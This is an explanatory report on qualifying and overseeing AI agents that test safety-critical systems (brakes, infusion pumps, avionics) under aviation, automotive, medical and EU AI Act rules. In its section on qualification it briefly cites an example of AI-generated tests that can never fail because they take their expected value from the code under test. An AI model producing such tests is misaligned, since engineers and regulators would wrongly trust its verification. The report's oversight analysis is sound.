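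Validating an AI judge takes more runs than validating an ordinary program because the AI's output can vary. An ordinary program that detects a faulty recording once will detect the same recording every time. If an AI judge misses a certain kind of brake fault 1% of the time, testing it on that fault once will probably not reveal the problem. Engineers would have to test it about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, so a suite of 1,000 cases would take about 300,000 runs. This may be practical because an AI can judge stored recordings without using the bench, but the company has to repeat the runs whenever the model changes. Engineers can make a model's output repeatable by fixing its random choices, but a slightly different recording could still get a different verdict.

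The hardest problem in qualifying an AI agent as a test tool is the lack of a complete specification. Compiler testers can trace each test to a rule in the C language standard. Bagnara estimates that a good validation suite needs tens of thousands of tests for a compiler and thousands for a program that checks coding rules. Under DO-330, a tool's operational requirements must be verifiable, consistent and detailed enough to show that its output corresponds to the activity it replaces. Nobody can write such requirements for "decide if the brake passed", because the agent may encounter recordings, log messages and faults that the engineers did not foresee.

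ISO 26262 offers four methods of qualification, and most of them suit a language model poorly:

- Confidence from use requires a record of the same tool doing the same job in similar circumstances, which each new model version interrupts.
- Evaluation of the tool's development process requires access to that process, which the buyer of a commercial model rarely has.
- Development under a safety standard starts from requirements, while a model's behaviour comes largely from its training data.
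- Validation is open to anyone who can run the model, but it needs a specification to test against.

### Whether a company can qualify a language model

Some engineers conclude that nobody can currently qualify a language model. Seres (2025) takes this view in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a talk about aerospace software. Seres wants teams that use an unqualified model to trace everything it generates and record whether someone has reviewed it. Without this record, reviewers cannot tell which requirements, code and tests came from an AI. A team that doesn't do this would need to qualify the model to a DO-330 level, which is "currently not feasible for LLMs". As an example of a fault that reviewers have to catch, Seres describes a test that can never fail because it takes its expected value from the function it checks.

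Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells AI software for checking engineering data, so the company benefits if its customers have to track AI output. The language models of 2025 were also much weaker than today's. But most of the difficulty arises because models change from version to version and have no complete specification, which greater capability alone does not fix.

The practical objection to reviewing everything is the time it takes. If an agent drafts 2,000 tests and an engineer needs ten minutes for each, the review takes 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. Validas makes the same point about tools in general. TCL1 requires no tool qualification, but checking a tool's output can take more work than qualifying the tool.

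A second view is that a company can qualify a language model for a narrow, fixed use. Seres does not rule this out, and recommends independent models that developers train and verify for each specific use. Validas argues that engineers can apply the existing rules of ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 to AI tools for development and verification. Neither gives an example of a qualified language model.

Letting an AI judge test results without human review would be a natural place to start, because DO-330 requires only TQL-5, its lowest tool qualification level, for a tool that can miss errors but not introduce them. The company would freeze the model and its instructions, restrict its inputs, specify what it must report, and test it on recordings with known faults. If it caught all of 300 different faulty recordings, the company could be 95% confident that its true miss rate was below about 1% for the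 kinds of fault in the set.

The weakness of this approach is that a use narrow enough to specify completely is often simple enough for an ordinary program. "Report a failure if the motor current exceeds the threshold within ten seconds" takes a few lines of code. Qualifying a model makes more sense if the rule is clear but the input is messy. For example, the agent might decide from a camera image whether the parking-brake lamp on the dashboard is off, steady or flashing. The engineers can list the lamp's states, the lighting conditions and the camera positions, and then test all the combinations.

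A third view is that engineers should check the model's output with a deterministic checker, a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, and qualify the checker instead of the model. Validas recommends a similar division for AI development, where the tools that train a model can be TCL1 because later verification catches their errors, while the verification tools usually need TCL3 and full qualification.

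For firmware editing, the checker could be a model checker, which searches for a way to make a program break a rule. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes one that has been in development since 2009 and now works with language models. Suppose the rule is that the parking brake never releases with the ignition off. The checker unrolls the program's loop a fixed number of times, say 50, and turns the result into a logical formula that is true only if the rule is broken at some point. A solver then looks for inputs that make the formula true. Any it finds show exactly how the brake could release. If it proves there are none, the rule holds for 50 passes through the loop, and a technique called k-induction can sometimes extend the proof to any number of passes. The language model can propose repairs to the code, and the checker tests each one against the rule.

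A deterministic checker still needs qualification. How much it needs depends on what the company stops doing because of the checker. Bagnara notes that a tool that checks coding rules must meet stricter requirements if a company uses it to justify dropping tests. Under DO-330, that would move the tool from criterion 3 to criterion 2, and at level A from TQL-5 to TQL-4. Dantas and colleagues, one of whom leads the development of the checker ESBMC, list compliance with safety standards among ESBMC's open challenges.

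For the parking brake, a small qualified program that compares the motor current with a threshold is better than an AI verdict, because engineers can specify it completely and its behaviour changes only when they change it. A model checker can verify the firmware against rules that engineers can write in logic, but it cannot detect a wrong rule. Neither program can detect that the tests omit an important case, so an engineer still needs to review the draft tests. Thomas and Wagner see a risk of both over-reliance on AI models and unwarranted rejection of them in safety engineering. The company can reduce both risks by using a strong model freely for proposals and accepting results only on evidence from a simpler program.

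### New standards for AI and functional safety

Standards bodies have begun to write documents about AI, but they focus mostly on AI inside products. The main published one is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that informs engineers but does not set requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design and develop safety functions. The problems it lists in verifying AI include the lack of a specification written in advance, the limits of test coverage and the unpredictability of the system. It also notes that some international standards explicitly forbid the use of AI.

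TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels. Level A is for AI that runs in the safety-related system. Level B is for AI that engineers use only during development, for example as an off-line support tool. It is divided into B1, if the function developed with AI can make automated decisions, and B2, if it cannot. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI with no effect on the safety function.

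The right level for an AI tester is unclear. A parking brake clamps by itself when the parked car starts to move, so the report's wording suggests B1 for any agent that helps develop it. Validas instead bases the distinction on the AI's own role, assigning B1 to AI that influences code or tests and B2 to AI that assists engineers. It also gives testing as an example of level C. The choice of level has little effect for now, because the report imposes no obligations at any level.

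The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Classes II and III cover AI for which those standards alone are not enough.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to TR 5469, technical specification TS 22440. Part 1 sets requirements, Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 contains examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, lists the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions" in the scope of Part 1. The word "verify" is not in the scope of TR 5469, and its inclusion brings AI testers clearly within the new document's scope. DIN also says engineers should use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards, so it would supplement the existing rules on tools, not replace them.

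It is uncertain how much the series will offer people who use AI for testing. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the British standards body's notice of Part 2, describes the series as a guide for developers who build AI into safety functions, which is a different use of AI. According to the notice, AI experts are writing the series with functional safety experts from the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. The documents are not finished. ISO/IEC's Part 3 was a committee draft, an early text on which national bodies comment, and the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

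The current edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, dates from 2010 and contains one well-known entry on AI. The entry is in a table of techniques for designing the product's software and covers only AI for fault correction, meaning AI that works out how to respond to faults while the product is running. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, summarises it more broadly, as a rule that the use of AI is not recommended above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The entry does not advise against an AI agent that tests a controller on a bench or repairs the controller's firmware during development, both of which the tool classes govern.

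The final vote on a new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), but IEC had not yet published the edition. Gofore, a consultancy, expected the main parts to become official in 2027 in its blog post *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025).

The 2025 voting draft of the new IEC 61508 limits all requirements on AI in the software part to references to outside guidance, which suggests that the old entry on fault correction will disappear. The draft scope of Part 1, as BSI published it, allows class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440 is finished, it will depend on incomplete requirements.

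For an AI tester, the more important change is a new annex on off-line support tools, which applies to every such tool whether or not it contains AI. EL-Sayed's presentation explains the scheme as IEC planned it in 2024, and the 2025 draft still had tables with the same ratings, although the final figures may differ. Engineers would rate three things:

- The impact class is TIC3 for a tool that generates or transforms something and can introduce an error into a safety function, TIC2 for a tool that can fail to detect one, and TIC1 for a tool whose errors matter little compared with human errors.
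- The detection rating is TD1 if the engineers detect errors directly in the tool's input or output, TD2 if they detect them in data derived from it, and TD3 if they do neither.
- The functional safety impact runs from 1 to 4.

Together these give a grade from TUS-1 to TUS-4, which determines what evidence the company needs. The planned grades for the parking-brake agent are as follows.

| Use of the agent | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 |
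|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked drafting (TIC2, TD1) | None | None | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| Unchecked judging (TIC2, TD3) | TUS-1 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |
| Firmware editing, judged by the agent (TIC3, TD3) | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 | TUS-4 |

The plan resolves EL-Sayed's complaint that the rules do not become stricter as the risk rises. Checking the tool's output would count directly, as it does in ISO 26262, but at the two highest impacts a checked tool would still need some evidence. At TUS-1 the plan highly recommends only a tool-use plan, the tool's classification and its user documentation, which a company could easily supply for an AI that drafts tests. At TUS-4 it also highly recommends evidence of the tool's architecture and of each module's design and test coverage. A language model's behaviour comes from training, not from designed modules, so a company that lets an AI edit high-impact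 firmware without independent checks could not supply that evidence in the usual form.

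## Who must approve test results in each industry

Tool qualification can reduce how much of an AI agent's output an engineer has to check, but someone still has to accept the test evidence for the whole product, and who that is depends on the industry. An aircraft maker has to satisfy a public authority, whereas a carmaker in the United States certifies its own cars. Medical device companies answer to the FDA in the United States. In the EU, most devices that carry real risk are assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated for this purpose. For industrial equipment, the general safety standard calls for an independent assessor.

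Few of these rules mention AI used for testing. The rest impose the same duties whether a technician, a script or an AI agent produced the result.

### Aircraft

To get an aircraft design approved in the United States, a company must show that the design meets every applicable requirement, tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how it showed this, and certify that it has complied. The FAA then makes its own finding on compliance. It cannot examine every document, so it delegates part of the work to designated engineering representatives, private engineers who may approve technical data within a set field. Many of them work for the applicant. A representative who accepts the test evidence for a brake controller, for example, signs a statement of compliance. Some large manufacturers hold a delegation for the whole organisation, which allows their own staff to make such findings on the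 FAA's behalf.

The authority receives only a small part of the evidence. DO-178C requires the applicant to submit at least three documents: a plan for the software's certification, an index of the exact configuration, and a summary of how the project complied and which known problems remain. The company keeps the test procedures and results, which reviewers can inspect and usually sample. If an AI agent judged 10,000 test runs, reviewers might look at a few dozen, and the rest would depend on the company's engineers who accepted them.

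The FAA's 2017 advisory circular AC 20-115D recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to show compliance and, as Tan notes, also recognises DO-330. The circular has no special provision for AI, so the usual rules on tool qualification apply to an AI agent unless the applicant persuades the FAA to accept another method.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs and the organisations that create them. Its guidance to these organisations describes compliance verification engineers, who approve compliance documents, including test programmes and test data, by signing them. Few rules in the four industries tie a named person so closely to test evidence.

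EASA has also written more about AI than the other regulators, though mostly about AI that pilots or air traffic controllers use. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship to the user.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions | Has no direct interaction with it |
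| 1 | Supports the person's analysis or decisions | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically, in cooperation with the person | Oversees the AI |
| 3 | Performs operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". According to Tan, it divides the levels further by the tasks the AI receives and the authority the person keeps. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, open for comment until 12 August, that adds Level 3, where the person may be at a distance or absent.

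An agent that drafts brake tests for an engineer resembles Level 1, and one that runs an approved sequence while a technician supervises resembles Level 2. The comparison has no legal effect, because the levels describe systems in operation. It is also a poor guide to risk, because a Level 1 agent that leaves a dangerous case out of the test plan can do more harm than a Level 2 agent on a guarded rig.

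One passage in EASA's conference paper does concern AI tools that approved organisations use, and applies DO-178C's logic to them. A tool may not need qualification if the company fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise the level of qualification should match the risk. A conference paper creates no obligations, but this one indicates how the agency thinks. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027.

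The same paper warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA wants that person to have a workable role, with training, responsibility, alerts and the means to override the system. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. This question also applies in test laboratories, where an engineer cannot realistically review 2,000 AI verdicts in one morning before releasing the software.

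EASA is still preparing its binding rules on AI. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave its date as 2026.

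The industry standard on AI in aircraft is also late. The European standards body EUROCAE and its US counterpart SAE are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and an older version of the working group's page gave a publication target of the end of that year. The current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in June 2027. The title has also been narrowed from a process standard for products "implementing AI" to "considerations" for systems that use machine learning.

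EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the subject of the forthcoming ED-324 as AI embedded in aerial vehicles and ground equipment, so ED-324 will not govern AI testers. It would cover a brake controller that used machine learning to detect a skid, but an AI agent that tested the controller would still come under DO-178C's rules on tools.

### Cars

ISO 26262 requires the carmaker to judge its own work before production. An assessor examines the safety evidence and recommends that the company accept it, accept it with conditions or reject it. At ASIL D, the parking brake's grade, the assessor must meet I3, the strictest level of independence. The release documents must then include the name and signature of the person responsible, and the version and configuration released. The standard is voluntary and is enforced mainly through contracts between carmakers and suppliers.

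European law adds an outside check. A manufacturer applies to one member state's authority for type approval, which is valid throughout the EU. A test organisation designated by that authority, called a technical service, carries out or witnesses the tests.

For a brake with complex electronics, Regulation 13-H also requires the manufacturer to submit a description of the system and its safety concept. The manufacturer keeps the more detailed analysis but must make it available for inspection. The authority may have a failure simulated in a single unit to see how the system reacts. For the parking brake, an inspector could cut the wheel-speed signal and see whether the caliper moves, regardless of what an AI concluded from the company's own bench tests. An inspector can test only a few faults this way, so approval relies on the manufacturer's documents for the rest.

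EU type-approval rules also let car manufacturers replace some physical tests with simulation if they validate the simulation against physical results. This is the closest the rules come to covering automated test evidence. The validation requirement applies to the model of the car, and there is no equivalent requirement for an AI that interprets the output.

In the United States, the manufacturer attaches a label certifying that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars in advance. The label names the company but no individual. Federal law forbids a manufacturer from issuing the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. NHTSA buys and tests some cars afterwards and can order recalls.

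An AI's test report would therefore reach a US regulator mainly after something had gone wrong, as evidence of how careful the company had been. The statute does not specify whether a company exercises reasonable care when it relies on AI verdicts that nobody checked. A carmaker that had measured how often its AI judge missed known faults would have much stronger evidence of reasonable care than one that had only bought a well-known product.

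The car industry's document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers the safety of AI inside road vehicles. It would apply to a camera system that recognises pedestrians but not to an agent that tests a parking brake. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists it alongside the draft ISO 22440, a planned series on AI and functional safety. The slides highlight the draft's Appendix C, on classifying and qualifying AI tools. If the published version keeps that appendix, companies will have their first international guidance written for this purpose.

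### Medical devices

In the US, the *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) requires medical device manufacturers to run a quality management system that meets the international standard ISO 13485. The standard replaced most of the FDA's own older requirements on 2 February 2026. The design rules cover all medium- and high-risk devices, as well as low-risk devices that run on software. If a company breaks the rules, the FDA can act against the device and against "any person responsible for the failure to comply".

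The FDA's final rule requires fewer signatures than its draft, which would have required manufacturers to obtain the signature of everyone who approved a record. The FDA (2024) dropped that requirement after companies objected that it seemed to cover every record. The agency explained that a signature and date are still necessary wherever ISO 13485 uses the word "approved". The standard uses that word for design outputs, such as the final firmware of an infusion pump, but requires only records of verification results. An engineer therefore has to sign for the firmware but not for each test result behind it.

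Elsewhere, ISO 13485 requires a company to record who authorised the release of finished products and, for implantable devices, who carried out each inspection or test. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, test records should also identify the tester. Neither standard covers how to record a test run by an AI agent. The safest entry would give the agent's exact version and the name of the person who started the run and is responsible for it.

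The new US rule is also less explicit about independence. The old rule required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 instead requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists. In response to comments about this gap, the FDA said the standard gives companies enough flexibility to balance their staffing against "the important contribution of independent review", and added that a successful system will need an approach similar to the old rule's. A pump maker can meet the wording of the new rule with a review by the people who built the pump. If those people also rely on an AI agent they configured themselves, nobody independent has seen the evidence.

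#### How the FDA scales checking to risk

Of the regulators covered here, the FDA has published the most detailed advice on how far to check automated judgement. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software that companies use to make medical devices or run their quality systems, and explicitly includes AI tools. The FDA first issued the final guidance in September 2025 and replaced it on 3 February 2026, the day after the new quality rule took effect. Like other FDA guidance, it is not binding, but the duty to validate such software is. ISO 13485 requires the validation effort to be in proportion to the risk.

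A company begins with the intended use of each function, because one program can have both harmless and dangerous functions. It then considers the reasonably foreseeable ways each function could fail, including some that are unlikely. For example, a power cut may be unlikely in any given month but foreseeable over the life of a factory.

Next, the company considers what a failure of the function could cause. If it could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, the function poses a high process risk, and the company scales its checks to the harm the device could do to a patient. Otherwise, it scales them to the potential harm to the production process and needs less evidence. The FDA's examples of high process risk include software that accepts or rejects products with "limited or no additional human awareness or review".

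A human check can lower the risk rating. For example, a system that orders materials and delivers them to the production line is rated intermediate risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use, because that person should reject a wrong delivery. If the system also does the checking, the risk is high.

The same reasoning works for an AI agent that tests finished infusion pumps at the end of a production line.

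| What the agent does | Process risk by the FDA's reasoning | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Records each pump's flow rate for an engineer to evaluate | Not high | A person makes the judgement from the data |
| Proposes a pass or fail, and an engineer examines the flow record before release | Not high, but higher than recording alone | The engineer should catch a wrong verdict |
| Passes or fails each pump, and nobody looks at the record | High | A wrong verdict could send a pump that overdoses patients to a hospital |

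The middle row applies only if the engineer actually reviews what the agent proposes. The FDA gives the deliveries the intermediate rating because the qualified person "should" reject the wrong materials. If the engineer approves whatever the agent proposes, the pump line in practice belongs in the bottom row.

When process risk is high, the FDA suggests considering more rigorous methods, such as scripted tests with step-by-step procedures and expected results, and independent review of the test plan when appropriate. When the risk is lower, a company can use exploratory testing, in which the tester designs tests while running them, or sometimes rely on an evaluation of the supplier. The guidance allows exceptions in both directions, since unscripted testing sometimes finds more faults in a high-risk function.

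The records also scale with risk. They should state the intended use, the risk analysis, what the company tested, the problems it found, its conclusion, and who did the testing and when. They should include a signature "when appropriate". In an example about software that manages defective products, one function prompts the user to decide whether products already sold need a correction or recall. The FDA rates this function as high risk and describes detailed scripted tests and a dated signature by someone with authority. It rates the software's electronic signature function as lower risk, for which a record of who tested it and when is enough.

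A company that buys its AI from a supplier can use the supplier's validation work as a starting point. The FDA accepts that auditing a software supplier may not be feasible, in which case the company can review the supplier's certificates, development practices and data protection instead. Continuous monitoring after installation can also reduce the initial validation effort. For an AI that judges test results, that could mean sending a pump with a known fault down the line every day and checking that the AI rejects it.

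Manufacturers of devices that need the FDA's strictest form of approval, such as implantable defibrillators, must notify the agency 30 days before changing production software if the change could lead to a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. They can usually include other software changes in their annual report. If a supplier updated the model behind an AI that accepts finished defibrillators, the manufacturer would probably have to send the 30-day notice. It could not give that notice in time if the update arrived unannounced, which is another reason to freeze the model's version.

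The guidance gives no recommendations on verifying or validating the software inside the device during design, which is the work that matters most for embedded software. It refers companies to the FDA's older guidance on software validation for that. Among development tools, it mentions those that test the software used in production or in the quality system. An agent that tests a prototype pump's firmware does not clearly fit either description. The manufacturer probably has to validate the agent anyway, because design verification is part of the quality system and ISO 13485 requires companies to validate the software they use there. The FDA's method of scaling would be a sensible way to do this, but the agency has not said so.

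The FDA sees some of this evidence before the pump goes on sale. It asks for system-level test protocols and reports in a submission for device software, with expected results, observed results and a pass or fail for each test. For riskier devices, it also asks for unit and integration tests. A reviewer can notice a wrong expected value, although the documents need not show that an AI wrote it.

#### Notified bodies in the EU

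In the EU, an infusion pump maker applies to a notified body, which audits its quality system and assesses the technical documentation, including summary results of software testing. The notified body can demand further tests or evidence. For most pumps, it examines the documentation for at least one representative device from each group of similar devices, rather than for every model.

The EU's medical device regulation also requires a named person to sign the declaration of conformity, stating their function and whom they sign for. Each manufacturer must have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who must make sure that the company appropriately checks devices before release. The company may not penalise that person for doing the job properly, which matters if they refuse to release a batch that an AI has passed. The regulation dates from 2017 and has no provision on AI used for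 testing.

### Industrial equipment

IEC 61508 has no regulator of its own. A company that works to it must appoint one or more people to take overall responsibility for a safety-related system, and must have an independent assessor judge whether the system achieves functional safety. The assessor is entitled to see all the relevant documents and speak to everyone involved, and then recommends accepting the system, accepting it with qualifications or rejecting it. This is more access than an aviation authority or a notified body usually uses, since the assessor can trace a single claim from the hazard analysis to the recording of a test.

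Suppose a company builds a packaging machine and an AI agent tests the controller that stops the blades when a guard opens. IEC 61508 has no separate rule for AI that judges tests, so the assessor would treat the agent as a T2 tool. The assessor would ask how the company justified relying on it and which recordings a person or another program had checked. The standard's grades of independence range from an independent person to an independent organisation, so an agent could help the assessor search the evidence but could not be the assessor. The company makes the final decision after the assessor's recommendation. Whether an outside body must also approve the machine depends on national and EU machinery law.

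### Where a person signs and where the company answers

In all four industries, the main legal duty falls on a company. Named people have a role at certain steps, which often don't directly involve the test results.

| Industry | Who carries the main duty | Outside approval before sale | Where a named person signs or is on record | Text on AI used in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The applicant | FAA or EASA | Delegated engineers (US) and compliance verification engineers (EU) sign for the evidence | A passage on AI tools in EASA's 2026 conference paper |
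| Cars, EU | The manufacturer | A national authority | The person responsible for release, if the company follows ISO 26262; an official on the approval | None in the type-approval law |
| Cars, US | The manufacturer | None | The person responsible for release, if the company follows ISO 26262 | None in the certification law |
| Medical devices, US | The manufacturer, and any person responsible for a breach | FDA, for most devices of medium and high risk | Signatures on approved documents; a record of who authorised release | FDA guidance, for production and quality-system software |
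| Medical devices, EU | The manufacturer | A notified body, except for most low-risk devices | The declaration of conformity | None in the device regulation |
| Industrial equipment | The company, through people it appoints | Depends on the machine and the country | The appointed people and the independent assessor | None specific to AI |

The European aircraft rule is the strictest on test evidence, requiring an engineer to sign the test data itself. US car certification is the loosest, since none of the documents the law requires before sale has to name an individual. US carmakers can still adopt the ISO 26262 signature, and they have good reason to, because they will want to know who examined the evidence if NHTSA asks.

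### Whether a signature without a check is enough

There is a reasonable case for accepting an engineer's signature on a list of 2,000 AI verdicts that the engineer has only scrolled through. The rules of these industries do not fix how many results a signatory must examine. A chief engineer who signs for an aircraft has not repeated the tests and relies on hundreds of colleagues. Authorities and notified bodies also approve products after looking at a sample. On this view, the signature records who is answerable, whether or not the engineer read the list.

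Critics reply that the signature is supposed to result from an examination. Tan holds that acceptance alone does not make work correct, and also calls for a record of what someone checked and against which specification. EASA's remark about the human in the loop supports this view. In explaining the signature rule, the FDA writes that it looks at whether a company meets "the substance of the requirements". That comment was about electronic and handwritten signatures, so it only weakly supports a general ban on careless signing.

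The chief engineer's reliance on colleagues is a weak argument for signing unread results, because those colleagues checked the evidence, as the rules required. If nobody looked at the AI's 2,000 verdicts, the rules on tools apply as though the engineer had not signed. The company would then normally have to qualify the agent under DO-178C or ISO 26262, and by the FDA's reasoning an agent that accepts products without real human review poses a high process risk. In each case, the breach is the missing verification or validation. A signature does not replace that work, and it may make matters worse if it leads an inspector to believe that a review took place.

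If the company has qualified an AI judge for a narrow task and keeps testing it with known faults, an engineer may sign off on the test results after examining a sample and the disputed cases. The engineer is then relying on evidence about the judge, much as a chief engineer who signs relies on evidence about colleagues and procedures.

Signing test results without reading them gives the signer little legal protection. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, even though he had delegated sanitation to others, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. The case arose under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which also governs medical devices, and a manager who lets an AI decide whether medical pumps pass their tests has the same kind of authority.

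Approval requirements are hard to enforce with paper records because a signature looks the same whether or not the engineer reviewed the results carefully. The FDA recommends that companies keep system logs and audit trails instead of screenshots and paper copies. A log can show which recordings the engineer opened, for how long, and how many verdicts the engineer overturned. If it shows 2,000 approvals in ten minutes and no recordings opened, an inspector has evidence that the engineer didn't review the results.

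## What EU law means by human oversight, and which AI it covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An AI agent that tests brakes in a carmaker's laboratory is probably not high-risk. AI inside the brake controller would be, but Article 14 will affect it only once the EU writes similar duties into its rules for cars.

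The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties, changed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery to a different part of the scheme. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the regulation's adoption date as 29 May 2026, but the official text is dated 8 July.

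### What Article 14 requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended text, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. They particularly address risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so oversight does not replace safe design.

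Article 14 also lists what the overseers must be able to do. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, illustrates the article with a smart insulin pump. In its example, a faulty sensor leads the AI to propose a wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. The table applies each ability to such a pump and to an AI that judges brake tests. The Act probably does not require these abilities for the brake-test AI, but a company could adopt them anyway.

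| What the overseer must be able to do | AI that sets doses in an insulin pump | AI that judges brake tests |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | The doctor knows for which patients the provider validated it | The engineer knows which kinds of fault it missed in trials |
| Watch for anomalies and unexpected performance | The doctor sees that the glucose readings no longer make sense | The engineer sees that the pass rate jumped after a model update |
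| Remain aware of automation bias | The doctor knows that people tend to accept a proposed dose unchecked | The engineer knows that a long run of correct verdicts makes the next one harder to question |
| Interpret the output correctly | The doctor can tell a measured value from a predicted one | The engineer can tell "the brake stayed open" from "the probe recorded nothing" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The doctor sets a different dose | The engineer records a fail despite the AI's pass |
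| Stop the system in a safe state | The pump returns to a dose rate that the doctor set | The harness cuts the motor's power and keeps the recordings |

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but does not require providers to show that overseers resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and examines how hard the awareness duty is to enforce. A provider can't know, for example, that a deployer will give one engineer 2,000 verdicts to review in a morning. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

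Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where, except in some police and border uses, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For an AI that can injure someone, the article requires only that a person can monitor it and intervene. AESIA thinks that human participation in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and that systems need stricter verification and governance when people can oversee them less.

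Providers do not yet have a finished standard for these duties. In December 2025, AESIA described prEN 18229-1, the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, as still under development. According to the European Parliament briefing, the only harmonised standard for high-risk AI published by October 2026 was on quality management.

### When AI in a product is high-risk

The Act has two routes into the high-risk class. One is a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement. The other concerns products, and the European Commission's *Article 6* sets two conditions for it, both of which must hold:

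- The AI is a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product.
- Under those laws, the product has to undergo a conformity assessment by a third party before sale or use.

A safety component is a part of a product or of an AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Regulation 2026/1744 added that a component fulfils a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. The provider determines what the component is meant to do, but the second part of the definition depends on what would happen if the component went wrong.

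The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide or a fire.

The 2026 regulation also states that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, automation, performance optimisation and similar tasks is not a safety component. But the next paragraph provides that AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, so the exclusion gives certainty mainly for AI whose failure could not hurt anyone.

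The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the amendment, but their test for a safety function is worded almost the same as the new definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission still presents them as a draft on its website. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, expects the final version by the end of 2026.

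### How the duties reach each kind of product

The rules for a high-risk AI system depend on which section of Annex I lists the product law. For laws in Section A, such as the medical devices law, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. For laws in Section B, very little of the Act applies, and the EU has to put matching requirements into the sector's own rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a legal update, lists motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail as Section B products. The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

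| Product with high-risk AI | How the duties in Article 14 arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump | Directly from the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial machine | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Car | Through vehicle type-approval rules | No date set |

For machinery, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules made under powers in an existing law. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and some of its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

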